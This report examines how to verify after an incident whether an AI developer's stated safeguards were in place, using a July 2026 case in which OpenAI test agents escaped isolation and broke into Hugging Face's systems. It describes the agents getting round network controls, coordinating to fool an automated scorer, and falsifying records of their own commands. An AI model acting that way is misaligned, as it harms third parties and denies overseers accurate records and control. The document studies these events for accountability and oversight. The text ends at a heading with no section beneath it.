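# Verifying after an incident that an AI developer's stated safeguards were in place

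## What AI developers promise and who checks after a failure

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish the dangers they test for and the precautions they take. They make similar statements less publicly to regulators, business customers and insurers. Verifying those statements after an incident means finding out whether they were true at the time, using documents, computer logs and witnesses. Auditors and courts have long checked such statements by banks, hospitals and card-payment companies. The first large case in AI was in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others.

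### The statements

The broadest document is the safety framework, where a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply at each capability level. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, compares twelve of these frameworks. In its summary, OpenAI's framework has two levels. OpenAI requires security controls and safeguards for models rated "High", which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a model is rated "Critical", meaning it could open new routes to severe harm, OpenAI is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

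A framework applies to all of a company's advanced models, while a system card is published with one model and describes its test results and safeguards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets a minimum for what large developers must disclose when they release a new model. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may put this in the system card.

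Both kinds of document contain evaluation commitments, which are promises to run stated tests at a stated time and to act on the results. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, sets numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks. If a model crosses one, Magic is to run dangerous-capability evaluations and add security and deployment measures, or halt development. Such promises are already in dispute. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for "loss of control" dangers, and that a watchdog group called the Midas Project said it had not done so. OpenAI may have carried out the assessments without publishing them, but an outsider cannot check this without its internal records.

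Deployment controls are measures applied to a model in use, such as filters, monitors, access limits and human review. The framework of G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has four risk levels. At Level 2, it lists real-time monitoring, prompt filtering, detection of anomalous behaviour and access controls, along with adversarial testing.

Under SB 53, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment (use of a model inside the company that built it). They do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so a customer or an insurer may never learn what the developer told the state.

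A company's statements to customers range from contract terms to advertising, and a complaint about them may concern what the company left out. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's office accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Insurers usually get a company's statements on an application form. A company applying for cyber insurance answers questions such as whether its staff need a second login factor to connect remotely.

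### Four questions about one safeguard

After an incident people ask whether the safeguards were "in place". That phrase runs together four questions, and each calls for different evidence.

- Did the developer promise the safeguard? The answer depends on the wording of the document in force that day.
- Did the safeguard exist? Code, configuration files and staff rosters bear on this.
- Was it operating at the relevant time? Here the examiner needs logs, or someone who was on shift.
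- Would it have prevented the harm? Documents rarely settle this, and somebody usually has to test or reconstruct what happened.

Auditors distinguish between design effectiveness, which is whether a control would do its job if it ran as described, and operating effectiveness, which is whether it did run that way throughout a stated period.

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer called Larch writes in a system card that an automated monitor watches every customer session in which its model can use the internet, and ends the session if the model tries to break into another computer. At 11 p.m. one Saturday, the model breaks into a hospital's booking system during a customer's session.

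Investigators find the sentence in the system card, so Larch did promise the monitor. They also find its code and records of sessions it cut off earlier in the month, so it existed. But its log stops at nine on Saturday evening, when an engineer switched it off to install an update, and resumes on Sunday morning, so it was not operating overnight. When the investigators replay the recorded session with the monitor switched on, it does not react, because the model had written its commands in an encoded form that the monitor could not read. Larch broke its promise, but keeping it would not have prevented the break-in at the hospital.

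Small changes to the facts would change the conclusion. If the monitor had cut off the replayed session within seconds, the two-hour-old gap in the log would explain the break-in. If Larch's own researchers had been running the session, the promise in the system card would not have applied, because it covers only customers. And if the monitor had only been planned when Larch published the card, the statement would have been untrue from the first day, whether or not a hospital was involved.

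Real accusations tend not to separate these kinds of failure. In a letter that several states sent to OpenAI in August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" test environment was either secure or isolated. But according to the same letter, the environment existed and the agent got out through a software vulnerability. That points to a weakness in design rather than a control that nobody built or that somebody had turned off.

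### Who examines, and how sure they must be

An audit attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on whether a company's statement is fair, judged against criteria that both sides know beforehand. It does not settle who is to blame or who must pay. If Larch had stated that its monitor ran throughout the month, the auditor would record Saturday night as an exception and judge whether it was material (important enough to affect someone relying on the statement), but might never look at the hospital.

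Auditors express their confidence as a level of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the auditor reaches it by testing evidence, often samples of records, until the risk of a wrong opinion is acceptably low. Limited assurance takes less work and supports the weaker conclusion that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the statement was materially wrong. Neither level corresponds to a fixed percentage.

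Checking a developer's safeguards after an incident requires criteria that someone can test, and safety frameworks are a poor source of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development, which makes it hard for an auditor to report that a company departed from its framework. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so they don't show how careful a company is in practice or whether it keeps its commitments.

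A regulator or a court decides whether someone broke the law, and a regulator can start with much less proof than it needs to win. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. At the end of September, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued in November. His office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state now has to prove those allegations.

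The usual standard of proof in an American civil case is a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the claim must be more likely true than not. Some civil issues require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the fact must be highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. SB 53 uses two of these standards in its protections for employees who report dangers. An employee who sues must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the report contributed to the company's action against them. The developer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate and independent reasons. A judge who thought the company's explanation only slightly more likely than not would have to reject it. The act specifies no standard for the Attorney General's penalty cases, so California's default of preponderance applies.

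The European Commission, by contrast, says its AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models, prefers to start with technical discussions with developers about compliance. If those are not enough, the office can demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines.

An insurer decides whether a contract obliges it to pay, and it reads the policy and the application form before any safety framework. A claims handler makes the first decision. If the policyholder disputes a refusal and sues, the ordinary civil standard of proof applies. The policyholder generally has to prove that the loss is covered, and the insurer generally has to prove any exclusion or false statement it relies on.

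The three examiners could therefore reach different results about the same overnight gap in Larch's log, and each could be right. The auditor might judge the gap too short to matter to a statement about a whole month. A regulator might treat it as a breach even though it made no difference to the hospital, while a court hearing the hospital's claim for damages would ordinarily ask whether the gap caused the loss. The insurer might pay, or refuse because Larch had written on its application that the monitor was never off. If it refused, whether the failed replay would help Larch would depend on the policy and the law that governs it.

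### The laws in December 2026

Three sets of rules supply much of the law that a regulator or court would apply to an advanced model.

- California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on each new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents.
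- New York's RAISE Act, which the law firm Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes as closely tracking the California law, adds a 72-hour deadline for most incident reports and a disclosure statement that large developers must file with the state, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.
- The EU's AI Act has since 2 August 2025 required providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which they can show they are doing by following a voluntary Code of Practice, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

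SB 53 requires large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks, so a developer that departs from its framework breaches the act even if nobody is harmed. A separate provision forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance. However, Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. The act also has a narrow reach. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover the July incident.

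New York's RAISE Act cannot yet be used to decide a case, but the state is preparing to enforce it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers has opened and that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November. In Europe, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

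### How much outside checking there has been

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers complied with their own frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standardised external audits existed. They also cited a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

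The first of those reasons is weakening, since a framework from 2025 can now be compared with a year or more of conduct. SB 53 has made more information public, although developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The lack of audits has changed least. New York's original act required an annual independent compliance audit, but Cooley notes that the amended version dropped it. In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require the use of an outside evaluator, but they removed that requirement before the final text, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Large developers in California need only disclose the extent to which they used one.

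Illinois's SB 315 is one of three state laws now enacted, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its definitions and duties are nearly identical to those of the California and New York laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies one large addition, a mandatory independent audit for large developers. Under the other two laws, an investigator who arrives after an incident may find no earlier audit to start from, and would then have to work out the criteria as well as the facts.

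## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work on their own with software tools, in a test environment with no direct connection to the internet. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. OpenAI and its critics agree on this account but disagree about whether OpenAI had described its precautions truthfully. The main public evidence is a technical report by OpenAI, an investigation by outside researchers, and a lawsuit by the State of California.

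### From the first warning to disclosure

The fullest chronology is in the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. These entries bear on what the company knew and when:

- Late May: Agents in training runs obtained internet access that OpenAI had not authorised. An internal team noticed instances of this, and also saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another.
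- 27 June: A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found agents using a shared software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- 4 and 5 July: The agents' traffic knocked out the server. After another alert, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and preserved its storage.
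- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations with a rebuilt server. Agents were on the internet again the next day.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands there and downloaded four private code repositories.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking about its own data.
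- 19 July: OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run. Staff did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.
- 21 July: OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public.

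The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitoring tool was working, and the people who received the alert traced it to the right evaluation but let the evaluation continue. An auditor who sampled only the tool's log would count that day as a success. To judge the safeguard as a whole, an investigator would also need the on-call staff's messages, their instructions for stopping a run, and a record of whether anyone had told them about the sightings in late May.

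The chronology also shows why a finding should specify who at OpenAI knew what, and when. OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Yet responders had found it on 27 June, and another team had seen agents using a message board a month before that. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, "with the benefit of hindsight". Messages and incident tickets from those weeks would help establish whether the signals' importance was clear only in hindsight, or whether someone raised the alarm at the time and got no answer.

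### The safeguards OpenAI had switched off

OpenAI wrote that it deliberately ran the tests without its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that steer a product's behaviour, or "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale to the public with such protections. The other, which caused most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

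The safeguards to examine are therefore the ones that were supposed to contain and monitor the tests. Proof that a customer-facing filter was off during the incident would show a broken promise only if OpenAI had promised to use that filter in testing too.

OpenAI's account supports the suggestion in the states' August letter that the containment was weakly designed. On 9 July the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them. OpenAI had also long used automated monitors to read its models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but mostly for staff's use of coding agents rather than for research runs like these. The monitoring system it now uses was not running on the ExploitGym agents. If OpenAI had publicly promised to monitor such runs, this gap would be far more damaging than a network control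 that the agents defeated.

OpenAI also describes how the incident might have been prevented. In preliminary experiments, it found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. With the instructions from its Codex coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of the original rate. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

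OpenAI ran these tests on its own safeguards after it knew what to look for. The last claim also doesn't show that the attack would have been prevented, since an alert had reached staff on 27 June and the run continued. OpenAI has since changed its rule and now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The monitor and the new rule might together have stopped the attack, but only a test of both would support that. The claims also carry some legal risk for OpenAI, because the better its available safeguards would have worked, the easier it is to argue that the company should have used some of them in testing.

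### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three researchers investigate the incident. They came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

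According to OpenAI, the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had already concluded that their own tasks were impossible.

Wijk and colleagues worked under terms that limit what their findings can prove. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August, instead of the two days originally planned. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. Until the third visit, they mistook "PHASEONE", an agent's name that recurs in the agents' messages, for a stage in a large project.

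OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sightings in late May and the detection on 19 July. Nearly everything the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The 27 June alert falls within the period, but the seven questions the parties had agreed on did not cover how OpenAI's staff handled it. Those questions concerned the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether the test itself had contributed. The parties excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

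The researchers analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching its data, and it provided more when the researchers asked, but they could not search its systems themselves. To check how complete the set was, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor might use a similar check. However, OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the message board, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both that copy and the transcripts.

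The researchers also could not run the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to it either. Without the model, nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the test with a safeguard switched on and see whether the agents behaved differently.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read in six days. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They checked samples of its work and found errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while. Wijk and colleagues write that they didn't notice the model lying to them but cannot rule it out. A court would probably want a person, or at least an unrelated model, to recheck any transcript that a finding depended on.

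OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had contained more than a hundred. The researchers took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating the text, but that they stand by their conclusions.

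Checking OpenAI's report was outside the scope of the researchers' investigation, and they did not see the report before publication. The two reports came out on the same day, 26 August, and give much the same account of the agents, but they do not independently confirm each other, because OpenAI drew partly on the researchers' findings and the researchers relied on OpenAI's data. The researchers' work does not corroborate what OpenAI says about the late-May sightings, the decision of 27 June or what would have prevented the attack.

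OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. According to OpenAI, CrowdStrike was among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, which may make the underlying work hard for others to obtain.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The researchers also found that some agents had tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, an agent had falsified the record of a command or its result. In one case, a command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Later versions of the technique let an agent appear to issue one command while it ran another.

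The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, and they wanted to be able to fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents were not trying to deceive an investigator. All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot. They found no transcript in which an agent used the technique on a large scale, but they acknowledge that careful forgeries would have been harder to detect.

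The agents under investigation could alter the record of their own actions, so their transcripts lack the independence that usually makes an automatic log more trustworthy than a witness. In an affected transcript, a recorded command doesn't prove that the agent ran it, and a harmless-looking command may hide something else. The 7% includes only the forgeries that the researchers caught, so the other 93% aren't necessarily accurate.

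The transcripts are still usable as evidence. An agent had to take visible steps to set up the deception, so an investigator can look for those steps and distrust what comes after them. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, where they often described what they were doing. A more ordinary problem is that most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

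Records held by another party provide a stronger check because they do not depend on the agents' own record. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. The two companies had separately found evidence of the same connection, which no single transcript could have established. Technical methods can also make later changes to a log detectable.

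The two reports seem to conflict on whether the tampering affected the logs. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a separate record. An investigator would need to find out whether such a record exists and, if so, compare it with the 96 transcripts.

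OpenAI's account of what happened to the earlier message board needs a similar check. The company told the researchers that moving to a new server on 6 July had wiped the old messages, but its report describes preserving the old server's storage. The new server may simply have started empty while the old data survived elsewhere. OpenAI's chronology includes the time of a message from 12 May, so at least some record of the earlier board remains. That record could help establish how much staff could see before the intrusion.

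### California's lawsuit

The states' August letter came before any of them sued over the incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the coalition's view that OpenAI had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. Once a company receives such a letter, it can hardly argue that an investigation is unforeseeable, so the letter matters to its preservation duty (the legal duty to stop deleting relevant records). The announcement also includes the accusation that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, which OpenAI says was never meant for release. Whether the model was released matters if a promise covered only released products.

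The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. The allegation that OpenAI misled people depends on what the company said, but the nuisance claim could succeed even if it had promised nothing.

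According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, identifies one of these policies as the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that the framework calls for.

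OpenAI's own chronology supports part of the state's case, since staff saw warning signs and testing continued. It doesn't establish that the assurances were false. To prove that, the state has to identify particular statements, show that they covered internal testing, and compare them with what OpenAI was doing on those dates. The Preparedness Framework allegation is the easiest to test, because the commitment is in writing and the system in question either covered these runs or did not. The state could start with OpenAI's admission that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on other work, although the company could answer that the framework did not require that kind of monitoring for test runs.

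The parties' accounts also conflict on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own tool raised the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI approached Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had publicly announced its incident but had not named OpenAI's agents as the cause. The alert record and the two companies' correspondence should settle this fairly easily. The answer bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring detected the escape at all.

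The complaint covers more than the July incident. It says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The difference looks bad for the company, but its legal weight depends on what counted as a loss of control, how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and whether OpenAI had ever implied that its public list was complete.

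An investigator would need a full list of the incidents to judge that, and the state says it has not received one. The state sued less than seven weeks after serving its September subpoena. In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Headwaters Wire quotes the allegation that the company "failed to substantially comply". A court could test these allegations by comparing the subpoena's wording with what OpenAI produced and considering any objections the company had made.

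OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. He pointed to its technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. His point about other labs has some support. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), evaluators including METR have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But common practice among developers doesn't show that one company's statements about its safeguards are true, and the independent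 report that OpenAI cites did not examine its safeguards.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, restitution, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the changes in practice and the surrendered profits probably matter more.

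By early December, news outlets had reported no answer from OpenAI in court and no ruling in the case. The latest coverage, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), concerns a newsletter of 22 November in which Bonta repeated his accusations. The state makes the factual claims in its complaint "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true. The complaint's counts of 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack are not independent evidence, since they match those that the METR and Redwood researchers had derived from OpenAI's data.

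The table applies the four questions from the previous section to the safeguards in OpenAI's testing.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | California Attorney General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI promise the safeguard? | Largely unanswered: the report describes the controls OpenAI intended, not its earlier public assurances | Not examined | Alleges public assurances of secure test environments and robust monitoring |
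| Did it exist? | Yes for network isolation and security alerts; the current chain-of-thought monitoring did not cover these runs | Partly: they confirm that classifiers were off and that OpenAI meant to isolate the agents | Alleges that OpenAI did not put required monitoring in place |
| Was it operating at the time? | Partly: gives dated alerts and responses from the company's own records | Safeguards out of scope, but the transcripts document agents getting past the isolation | Alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape |
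| Would it have prevented the harm? | Claims that product safeguards would have flagged the attack and that current monitoring would have given over a day's warning | Not examined | Alleges that the attack was foreseeable, given a flawed environment and poor oversight |

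## Fixing what was promised on the day

To tell whether a developer kept a promise, an examiner needs the exact wording that applied at the time. Developers revise their safety frameworks, sometimes without announcing it, and describe the same safeguards in firmer or looser terms elsewhere. The examiner collects the versions of the framework, checks them for unannounced edits, gathers the developer's related statements, and rewrites the important sentences as claims that records could disprove.

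The relevant date depends on who is asking. A regulator usually needs the text in force when the company acted. An insurer needs what the company had told it when the policy began, and a customer's lawyer needs what the customer had read before signing.

### Collecting every version

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tried to collect every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, using a procedure that an investigator could copy. Zhu listed the versions from each company's own pages, then its announcements, then dated captures in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages. Zhu used other people's trackers only as leads. Zhu saved each file as published, noted its origin, and computed its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes). The collection contains 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Zhu knew of three more versions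 but could not retrieve them.

A version number is not enough to identify a text. Nine times, a developer changed the wording of a file but kept the same web address or version label. Most of these edits were trivial. When OpenAI replaced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in June 2025, for example, it changed some punctuation and removed a duplicated passage. Meta made more substantial edits to its framework but still labelled it version 1.1. A copy from 28 March 2025 no longer covers models that only match the most advanced ones, and Meta had also reworded the trigger for withholding a model.

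Old versions can also disappear. The changelog for Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed the three earlier versions from the portal where it publishes the framework. Someone investigating an incident from the spring of 2026 could read Anthropic's description of what changed but would have to ask for the earlier text. Regulators may have copies, since signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must send the AI Office each framework update within five business days.

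### Edits the developer did not announce

Zhu also measured how much a reader would miss by relying on developers' own accounts of their revisions, such as changelogs and announcement posts. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. For four of the pairs, all from xAI, the company had published no account at all. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes:

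| How the developer's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Named the commitment or general subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of material changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. An investigator should keep them apart, because a vague changelog entry at least shows where to look. Microsoft, for instance, wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework when it went from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". Version 2 kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned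 the difference, even vaguely.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. On the 64% measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If only the changes that went entirely unmentioned count, the rates are almost the same (33% and 30%). Developers seem to describe weakenings more vaguely rather than omit them more often, and Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to conceal them.

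The individual classifications need checking before anyone relies on them in a dispute. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disagreements alone, while Claude models did the first round of coding and all the independent re-coding. Two other Claude models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or vague, although their overall rates were within a few points of Zhu's. Zhu has published the texts and the coding, so an examiner can check one against the other.

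The safest approach is to compare the files directly. A redline, which marks every edit, makes this easy, but only Anthropic publishes them, and it did not publish one for its largest revision, version 3.0 in 2026, which contained 86 material changes. In one of them, Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into the Frontier Compliance Framework without saying so in its account of the revision. It had previously written that it expected those audits to include sampling the "operating effectiveness" of its controls. In the framework, it wrote more generally that it regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. An auditor who read only the new text would not know that Anthropic had once described a particular method.

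### Gathering the related statements

Companies often make the same promise in several places and in different words. In its framework, OpenAI promised to release information about its test results for "major deployments". *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the same version, said the company would publish its findings "with each frontier model release". The announcement makes it harder for the company to release a new model and argue that it was not a major deployment.

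The file should also include executives' public remarks. Fortune (2026) quoted a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was more careful in the system card, where it wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that the model reached this level but could not rule it out. An examiner would treat the system card as the better record of the company's decision and keep the post as evidence of what the public heard.

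Contracts and letters to regulators are harder to obtain, and may contain firmer promises because the recipient asked for specifics. A contract may repeat parts of a framework or refer to it. It may also include a clause that nothing outside the contract is part of the deal. That clause could stop a customer from relying on a blog post in a contract claim, but it would not normally stop a regulator from relying on the post.

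Sometimes the examiner must also decide which of two documents is legally binding. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as detailed but voluntary, and considers the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's SB 53, much thinner. A departure from the policy might therefore not count as a departure from the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow. It could still matter if Anthropic had told someone that it was following the policy.

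### Sorting the sentences

Once the texts are together, the examiner can sort each sentence by how firmly it binds the company. These examples come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and, for the first, from the GPT-5.3-Codex system card:

- **Statement of fact:** OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that its monitoring system ran over all internal use of Codex through standard scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools). That was either true or false on the day.
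- **Firm promise:** For models with High capability, OpenAI will require on-call staff to monitor security logs around the clock. A shift with nobody on call would break it.
- **Conditional promise:** If a model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI will publish information about its safeguards. The examiner has to establish the condition before looking for the publication.
- **Matter of judgement:** OpenAI will work with outside testers of its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it and good testers are available. OpenAI could decide against it every time without breaking this promise.
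- **Aspiration:** "We expect to continuously improve our safeguards over time." No single record could prove this false.

Zhu's coding rules are a first guide to how strong a promise is. "Must", "will" and descriptions of current practice rank highest, followed by "aim to" and "expect to", then "may" and "consider", with "recommend" at the bottom. But the verb alone can mislead. OpenAI used "will" about outside testers, but the words before it leave the decision to the company. Zhu also treats items after "including" as part of the promise and items after "for example" as illustrations. This convention is sensible, but a court would not be bound to follow it.

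Many sentences in safety frameworks state aspirations or depend on judgement. Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks low scores partly for this reason. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them in advance. The low scores are partly a choice, because a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On risk governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%.

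These scores measure both how much a company commits to and how clearly it writes, so a framework with a low score can still contain testable sentences. Even a discretionary clause can be partly checked. If a company promised to "consider" a pause, an examiner can ask for evidence that someone considered it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

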